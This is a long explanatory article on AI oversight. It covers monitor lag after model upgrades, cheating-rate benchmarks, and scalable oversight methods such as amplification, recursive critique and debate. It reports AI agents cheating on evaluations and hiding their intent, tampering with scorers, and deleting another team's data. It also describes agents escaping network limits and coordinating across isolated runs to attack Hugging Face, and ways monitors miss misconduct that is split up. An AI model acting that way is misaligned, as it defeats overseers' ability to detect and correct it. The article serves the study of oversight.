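When a company upgrades its coding agent, the agent's behaviour changes at once, but the company's alert thresholds and filters are still tuned to the previous model. Carlucci and colleagues call this a "model swap discontinuity". Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* explains that the monitor keeps grading the new model against the old one until someone updates the rules. Monitoring can also fall behind when staff start using a model before the company has finished testing it or built suitable monitors.

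An invented example shows how such a gap could go unnoticed. Suppose that agents misbehave in 100 sessions a week, and the monitor catches 95% of familiar misbehaviour but only 40% of unfamiliar kinds. With the old model, all the misbehaviour is familiar, so the monitor catches 95 cases and misses five. The new model misbehaves just as often, but half the cases are unfamiliar, so the monitor catches about 67 and misses about 33. Anyone who counted only the alerts would see a fall of almost 30% and might conclude that the new model was better behaved.

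The update budget determines how long the monitor stays out of date after a model upgrade. If retuning takes four weeks and a new model arrives every twelve weeks, the monitor is out of date a third of the time. Developers who retrain a reward model in rounds can choose how far the policy moves before the next update, whereas a model upgrade changes the agent's behaviour all at once.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how controls can weaken more slowly. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards can weaken together. Agents also write tests and documentation, which reviewers later use to judge what is normal. If an agent has a consistent blind spot, its tests will tend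 to share it.

The researchers based this analysis on public descriptions of how the controls should work, and had no operational data to confirm that the problems occur. Their method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that learned to avoid its monitor would violate that assumption and could make the lag worse.

### Keeping the monitor's verdict out of training

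A company could also train the agent to stop doing what the monitor flags. The monitor's verdict then becomes a proxy score, which the agent can raise either by behaving better or by only appearing to. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's written reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to written reasoning.

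Under this advice, a company should not reward the agent for reasoning that the monitor rates well, because doing so could make the monitor less useful for detecting problems. The company can still investigate what the monitor finds, restrict the agent's permissions or repair a faulty training task. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read that reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy against grading reasoning.

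Even without such training, a model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to its conduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated, and that others considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI later asked the models about their conduct, they identified the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore combines an AI monitor with manual review.

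### When cheating moves the yardstick

A new kind of behaviour can also distort the measurements that companies use to decide how much oversight a model needs. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

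| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. To see how this can happen, imagine ten attempts at a long task, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. The success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 50% if it discards them and 70% if it counts them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the treatment of cheating determines whether this task is longer or shorter than the horizon. Discarding the cheats also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very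 wide interval in the middle row.

METR's usual rule was adequate when cheating was less common. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

A change that was obvious on METR's software tasks hardly showed in AISI's cyber tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs of each model. Differences that small could be due to chance. A company that had retested its new model on only one of the two sets of tasks might have missed the change.

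Fixed tests can give wrong results even when no agent cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, each with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

These flaws matter more as agents improve. If a weak agent fails 400 of the 500 problems, at most about a fifth of its failures can come from those 82. If a stronger agent fails only the 138 audited problems, the flawed tests could account for most of its failures. The benchmark can also overstate an agent's ability. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how agents could find information in SWE-bench Verified about a project's later state, which nobody fixing a real problem would have. A frozen benchmark like this can both reject good work and accept copied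 work, and a single score doesn't show how often each happened.

### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing its agents in July 2026, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training runs and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

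The evaluators had not expected the agents to cooperate. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. Such cooperation is hard to detect with a monitor that reads one transcript at a time, because each transcript may contain only a small and fairly harmless-looking part of the joint effort.

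The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's incident report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after it began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The 30-minute review in OpenAI's published figures applies to internal coding traffic, whereas the attack came from an evaluation, so the two delays aren't directly comparable. But the slow discovery shows why 99.9% coverage in one part of a company gives little assurance about the rest.

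One repair failed almost at once. According to *Who Can Say No?*, OpenAI erased the agents' message board and rebuilt a service they had used, but they responded by setting up another board. OpenAI later took broader measures, including a two-week pause, announced in August, in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release.

### Two cheating rates for the same model

Incidents show what agents have done but not how often they would do it. Two public trackers try to measure this. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents difficult assignments whose context implies that they should do their own work, and plants a clue that leads to a forbidden shortcut. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as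 cheating, even if the attempt fails.

Across ten categories, the average rate ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December and reported much lower rates for the best performers, five Anthropic and OpenAI models that scored between 0.7% and 9.5%. In the table, the exact Gray Swan rates come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the GPT-6 Astra range comes from Gray Swan's announcement.

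| Model | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software engineering only | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 0.7–9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Software engineering makes up only a tenth of CheatBench's average, which also covers categories such as mathematics, creative writing and board games. GPT-6 Astra never cheated in the software category but cheated in 90% of the mathematics episodes, so a tracker with a different mix of tasks could easily rank it among the best.

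The two trackers also count different acts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using. CheatBench's software category would not record this, because it looks only for attempts to find the existing fix. The difference in what they count may explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash has a rate of 5% in that category and 62.8% on Gray Swan's tracker.

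Neither figure estimates how often an agent cheats in ordinary work. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. The differences between models may be more useful than the rates themselves for choosing a monitor's settings. In September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that the lowest rate on CheatBench was 48.2%. The lowest rate in the later table, which includes Claude Opus 5.5, is 11%. Cheating can also increase with newer models. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found the opportunity. AISI saw no tendency for stronger models to cheat more. A company therefore can't predict from a new model's general ability whether its monitor will face more cheating or less.

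### What updates have achieved

Changing the instructions is the update that takes the least effort, and it can reduce cheating substantially. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

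Models searched the web for solutions less often, and a larger share of the remaining cheating involved probing the test's own infrastructure. A monitor that looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and stricter instructions increased cheating in four models.

Phan and colleagues also found that a short reminder such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but not reliably. They point out that an explicit ban may tell the agent that someone is checking, so tests that include one could underestimate cheating in ordinary work, where nobody lists every forbidden shortcut. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that such guardrails sometimes work well but that smarter systems may find new ways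 around them.

Monitoring has also led to fixes during training. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned, and to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The rollback removed a learned habit from the agent itself, which a better monitor alone could not have done.

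METR considered OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring for a similar reason. OpenAI had detected cheating and concealment by the model during internal use and shared the incidents with METR. METR took this as a sign that the monitoring would also detect more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A future drop in reported misbehaviour would be hard to interpret for the same reason. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It adds that testing a model before release can't settle whether this has happened, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Companies could publish some of the missing evidence. GovAI recommends that they report the time between an attack and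 its detection, and the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review. If companies reported both figures for the weeks before and after each upgrade, using attacks modelled on the new agent's behaviour, outsiders could see how far the monitor had fallen behind and how quickly it recovered.

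## Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones

The people who review escalated coding sessions mostly read summaries, because they don't have time for the full transcripts. Recursive decomposition is another way to judge something too large for one reader. It splits a question into sub-questions, and splits those again, until each is small enough to judge directly. Each judge spends a short time on one of these smallest sub-questions, called leaf questions, and the method combines their answers into a verdict on the whole.

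### A person and copies of the model

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed an algorithm called iterated amplification. It trains a model to answer questions that are too hard for the person supervising it:

1. The person receives a question and asks a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the sub-question. The person and the model repeat these two steps a fixed number of times.
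3. The person combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that answer directly, without the sub-questions. Copies of the improved model then help the person with the next questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. The standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits questions and combines the results, not from a score or an answer key.

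Suppose the person asks five sub-questions each time and the model imitates perfectly. After one round, the model answers as the person would alone. After two rounds, it answers as the person would with five helpers like themselves, a team of six. After three rounds the team has 31 members, and after ten it has about 2.4 million. The real person still only asks five questions and combines five answers each time.

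If the rounds continued without end, the model's answers would approach those of a person who can consult unlimited copies of themselves, each of whom can consult more copies. This team is an imperfect stand-in for full-information evaluation. Together the copies have unlimited time and can read every relevant document, but they all share the original person's mistaken beliefs, and none thinks for longer than one short turn. If an insight normally takes a month of immersion in a subject, the team will reach it only if that month of thought can be divided into short, separate tasks.

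Asking a person to take part in every example would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. The first model's sub-answers changed as it learned, so they had to keep updating the second model to handle a distribution shift that the agent in training was creating.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks, with a simple program in place of the person who breaks questions into smaller ones. In one task, the model was given the way a single shuffle rearranges 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 repetitions. The program repeatedly halved the problem. To find where an item ends up after 40 shuffles, it asked where the item would be after 20, and then where 20 more would take it from there. Questions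 about a single shuffle, which needed no further splitting, always received correct answers.

The model learned the five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on known correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The program demonstrated its method between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a right answer at one level depends on several right answers from the level below.

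These conditions were very favourable, because the splitting method was known to work and the training questions included every kind of sub-question the program would ask. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split up real tasks. On a real task, the developers would have to make sure the training questions covered the sub-questions, or the model would be answering questions unlike any it had trained on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard, in which the person, with the model's help, also inspects the model each time the training target changes.

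### Rewarding an agent instead of having it imitate

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. This method uses the helpers to judge results instead of producing them. The user trains a first agent with an ordinary reward model. That agent helps the user evaluate the work of a second, more capable agent, which later helps evaluate a third. If the second agent writes a fantasy novel, for example, the first can summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The user's verdicts train a reward model, and reinforcement learning trains the second agent to score higher on it.

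In iterated amplification, the model learns to reproduce answers that a person and their AI helpers can already work out together. In recursive reward modelling, the person and helpers only have to recognise a good result, so the agent may find one that none of them would have thought of. But the agent is now maximising a score, which brings back the problem of over-optimisation.

The user must also divide the evaluation without leaving anything out. If the helpers check a novel's plot, grammar and characters but nobody checks for plagiarism, training won't discourage plagiarism. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next or the process can correct them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds the problem of detecting deception, which could arise in the reward model as well as in the agent.

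### Summarising books that the judges have not read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried decomposition on a task that takes people a long time to judge. They trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels of more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into pieces. The model summarised the pieces, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained.

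| Level | What the model summarised | Tasks per book |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 |
| Second level | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | About 20 |
| Higher levels | Two to eight summaries from the level below | A few |

The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, so that it had some idea of the story so far.

Human labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for that task. When the model summarised earlier summaries, the labellers judged the result without seeing the book. For the final summary of a typical book, the input was probably about three summaries, which together were no more than about 1% of the book's length.

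The small query budget saved a lot of time. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The update budget was large, and Wu and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons of the latest policy's summaries, trained a reward model on all the data so far and ran reinforcement learning again. They restarted each run from a model trained only on the written examples, because reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied. For example, the model at one point strongly favoured summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects". Wolf and colleagues later found the same advantage in restarting the policy.

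For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Their ratings are a proxy for full-information evaluation. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, ratings that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

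Summaries of whole books also received lower ratings than those for any of the separate tasks, which suggests that errors built up as summaries were themselves summarised. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the passage the model was given did not make this clear, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A labeller one level up would see only that summary, and so would give a good rating to a higher-level summary that faithfully repeated the mistake.

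Other errors came from what the leaf summaries left out. Each level cut the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length, so minor details disappeared. If a character's resentment grows through small remarks in 20 chapters, each remark may be too minor for its chapter's summary, even though the resentment is a main theme of the book. A detail that becomes important only at the end of a mystery can disappear in the same way.

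Training the model on leaf summaries also changed its tasks higher up, because those summaries were the text that the next level had to summarise. Wu and colleagues did not measure this shift, but they generally found that more training on the leaves improved summaries one level up. Human judges agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to work from were incoherent. Training on the whole tree gave no better results than training on its first branch. The last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why.

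They think fewer errors might have built up if labellers could check the original book. They didn't try this, partly because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, though later models can take in more. Access to the book would have enlarged the query budget only where a summary looked confused or contradictory, but the false marriage proposal looked plausible.

### Judges who see one step of an argument

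The book experiment depended on what GPT-3 could do, but trials with people alone can test whether splitting up a judgement works in itself. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) asked whether judges who each see one step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. This line of research is called factored cognition.

In an experiment by Ought, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim passed only if every step did. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments and compared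 the results with the verdicts of the experts, who had read the whole review.

| What the judges received | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were false | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 0% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 18% | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations | 42% | 9% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the full method was clearly of some use. However, Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates separately for each row, after seeing the data. Two other settings for the full method gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The difference between the last two rows could also be due to chance.

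The method rejected most true claims partly because every step had to pass. The arguments in the last row had about four steps on average. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 20% of the time, they will accept a true claim with four steps only 41% of the time (0.8^4). They will reject a false claim if they find a single bad step. Adding steps therefore makes false acceptances rarer but false rejections more common, unless the smaller steps are easier to judge.

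Ought examined the errors under one setting, in which the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges failed to notice that essential evidence was missing. The second expert could answer only with quotations, and often no short quotation shows that evidence is missing. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the evidence that they were adults was spread through the review.

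Among the 12 true claims that the method rejected, six had evidence that was ambiguous or indirect. One reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a long, sympathetic description of the main character's bad day, but a reader could learn little about the film's quality from any single sentence. These failures resemble the lost themes in the book summaries, even though people did all the work here. The cases were fixed and no agent was learning from the judges' verdicts, so the failures did not come from an agent-made shift.

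### How errors in the leaves add up

Suppose an answer is right only if judges answer all 50 of its leaf questions correctly, and they get each one wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judges get all 50 right with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the answer fails about 39% of the time. With 200 leaf questions, it fails about 87% of the time. To keep the failure rate at 1% with 50 leaf questions, the judges could get only about one leaf question in 5,000 wrong.

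Many tasks tolerate more error. A book summary can still be useful if it gets a minor scene wrong, as can a cost estimate with a small error in one item. How much an answer depends on each leaf matters as much as the number of leaves, and later debate protocols explicitly limit this dependence.

Where every leaf matters, having several judges answer each question can help. If three judges decide by majority and their errors are independent, a 1% error rate per judge falls to about 0.03% per leaf. The chance of at least one wrong answer across 50 leaves then falls from 39% to about 1.5%, for three times the work.

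This works much less well if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the 1% error rate comes from questions that mislead every judge and the other half from independent slips. Three judges per leaf would reduce the failure rate only to about 22%, and adding more judges would leave it there. Iterated amplification answers all its sub-questions with copies of one model, so shared mistakes are likely. To expose them, developers may need to use a different model, split the question differently or check the original source.

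Correlation between errors on different leaf questions instead makes the final answer fail less often. If the judges get all 50 leaves wrong in the same 1% of cases and all of them right otherwise, the answer fails only 1% of the time. But an agent trained against the judges can make those cases common, as best-of-n sampling does.

### Criticising the criticism

Recursive self-critiquing narrows the judge's task by adding layers of criticism. People first answer a question. A critic then compares two answers and gives a verdict on the question, another critic compares two of those critiques, and so on. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether each stage is easier than the one before. Later critics have more to read, because they receive all the earlier answers and critiques, but they can concentrate on the points in dispute.

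Thirty-two graduates worked on 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five exams. A critique of critiques takes about as much work as five separate answers, so the study compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort. The last column gives the better of two such votes, one among answers and one among first-level critiques.

| Exam | Answers | Critiques of answers | Critiques of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
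|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and people generally spent no longer on the later stages. But most of the gain came from using more people. Critiques of critiques added between zero and four percentage points over the best vote, and four points on a 64-question exam is fewer than three questions. The researchers also tried a third layer on English and mathematics, which brought accuracy to 67.2% and 93.8% respectively, again at most four points above the best vote.

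The researchers then asked people to judge the work of AI models that outperformed them on two harder exams. Alone, people answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English questions correctly. When they judged answers and critiques from Qwen2.5-72B, the larger of two models, they reached 65.6% to 70.3% in mathematics and 64.1% to 71.9% in English. Across both models, people were more accurate than the model's previous stage in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 percentage points. Adding layers did not reliably help. In three of the four series, people did worse with the third layer than with the second.

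Models were much less successful at criticising themselves. In most tests, their critiques did not reliably outperform their first answers. The researchers looked more closely at two small models on questions that each usually, but not always, got wrong. The table shows how often the critic reached the right answer, depending on the two answers or critiques it received.

| What the critic received | Gemma 2 9B, first layer | Gemma 2 9B, third layer | Qwen2.5 14B, first layer | Qwen2.5 14B, third layer |
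|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When both inputs were wrong, the critics almost never reached the right answer, and when the inputs disagreed, the critics chose between them little better than chance. Questions that produce two wrong answers are probably harder than average, which accounts for some of the low figures in the last row. Even so, these layers mostly preserved shared errors. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better critics. The human results are more encouraging, but the exam questions stayed the same throughout and no model learned to write critiques that mislead people.

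### Chains of overseers

Another way to divide the work is to split the gap in ability between evaluator and agent into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misconduct, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating for the game, like a chess player's. The Guard's chance of winning is

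1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating in a particular game from its general rating, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They model skill at a game as flat until general ability is high enough to play it, then rising linearly with general ability, then flat again when there is nothing left to gain. The slope can differ between the two roles. In the debate and wargame tests, for instance, stronger models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis.

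The table gives the estimated success rate of nested oversight when the final system's general rating is 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side of a debate is correct | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
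| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Adding overseers narrows the gap at each link in the chain, but every link has to hold. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage in some game over Houdinis of equal general ability. A single Guard facing a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher would win 50% of the time. With two links of 200 points each, each Guard would win 76% of the time and the chain would hold 58% of the time. The chain would hold 52% of the time with four links and 37% with eight. If Guards had no advantage, splitting the gap in two would reduce the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

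This calculation also assumes that the links fail independently. If related models share a blind spot, they may all miss the same misconduct. The later overseers would then add little protection, although the chain would not always be less likely to hold.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and many would be obvious to a person. In the wargame, describing a clever escape counted almost as much as being able to carry one out. The models played from written instructions and did not train against their Guards. Training against a particular Guard could make an agent better at evading that Guard without changing the agent's general rating, and the formula would then overestimate the Guard's chances.

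### New cases made of familiar parts

Decomposition helps with a new case if the parts of the case are familiar. In the shuffling task, the model kept meeting new arrangements of the 64 items, but each leaf question was about a single shuffle. The 40 books in the final test were also new. A model trained only on each tree's first branch (one group of leaves and the summary that combines them) did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every level, because all the tasks were so alike. If an agent finds a longer or more elaborate solution made from familiar steps, the judges can still check it, although more steps give them more chances to make a mistake.

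Splitting a judgement into parts does little if one of the parts is new. Suppose a coding agent steals data in a way no reviewer has seen before. Dividing the program into short functions may give a reviewer the right 20 lines and plenty of time to read them, but the reviewer still has to recognise what those lines do.

A case can also be new only in how its parts are combined. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $1,000, and an agent makes ten payments of $900 to the same account. A judge who sees one payment at a time will accept all ten. A question about the total paid to each account would catch this, but only if someone thought to ask it. An agent trained against the longer list of questions might then learn to spread the money over several accounts. Monitors that read one transcript at a time can likewise miss a violation spread across several transcripts.

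*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests using one agent to propose how to divide an evaluation into smaller questions and another to point out which questions the proposal leaves out. This could catch omissions that the person evaluating overlooked, if that person can tell a serious omission from a trivial one.

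## The 2018 debate proposal and how little the judge must read

Recursive decomposition depends on someone asking the right sub-questions. Debate gives that job to two competing AI systems, each trying to lead the judge to the weakest point in the other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human judge to answer, or even check, alone.

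### The game

A debate has four steps:

1. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
2. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most useful true information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Developers train the agents by having copies of one model play against each other. If people don't have time to judge every game, a reward model trained on their verdicts can judge most of the games. After training, developers can use the opening answer and skip the rest of the debate.

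The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a lying agent will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training should push both towards honest answers. Neither agent has to defend a false position, so both may defend the same true one. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

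In one example from the 2018 proposal, a person asks where to go on holiday. The first agent, Alice, suggests Alaska. The second, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes. The judge then has to settle only the question where the debate ended, which is whether the passport can arrive in time.

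A full comparison would be a tree containing every destination, the reasons for and against each, and the objections to those reasons. The debate follows a single path through this tree, but that path is evidence about the rest because each agent chose its best available move. If Bali had a worse flaw than the passport problem, Alice should have raised it. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the final score, and one game between strong players is evidence of which opening was better. An agent that switches answers halfway, for example from Alaska to Hawaii, loses, and this rule keeps the debate on one path.

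### Why a fast judge can decide very hard questions

To study the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that makes no mistakes but has limited time. The program must run in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They asked which problems such a judge could decide with the debaters' help.

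PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The time can be enormous, because a computer with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 states, or about 10^30, before it has to repeat one. The theorem in the 2018 proposal states that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play leads to the right answer, in a debate with a polynomial number of turns.

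Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. At each turn she must split her count between two halves of the range:

1. Alice claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count.
2. She claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again disputes the second.
3. She claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second.
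4. She claims that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob disputes 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up and test a single number. If a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob can keep choosing a false half until one number is left. If Alice's counts are all true, he has nothing to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of 2^100 numbers would take 100 rounds.

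The same halving works for any long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the midpoint, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until only one step is in dispute, and the judge checks that step. A computation with polynomial memory takes at most an exponential number of steps before it repeats itself, so a polynomial number of halvings is enough.

In the formal proof, Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has another statement, and so on, until the judge accepts her case. It is a textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this alternating form. A polynomial-time judge working alone can decide the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies an answer and evidence for it, the judge can decide the problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If two agents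 alternate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE.

However, an honest Alice has to know what the memory contains halfway through a computation of up to 2^100 steps, so the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this assumption limits how far the original framework applies, and later protocols are designed to avoid it. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows only that a judge's lack of time need not prevent correct verdicts.

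### A judge who sees a few pixels

Irving and colleagues also tested debate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge saw only the four or six they revealed. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

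The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. Its query budget was a handful of pixels, and its update budget was zero because it stayed frozen during the debates. The agents did not learn either; they searched for good moves by trying thousands of continuations against the judge. The image's correct label stood in for full-information evaluation.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar must commit to one answer |
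|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

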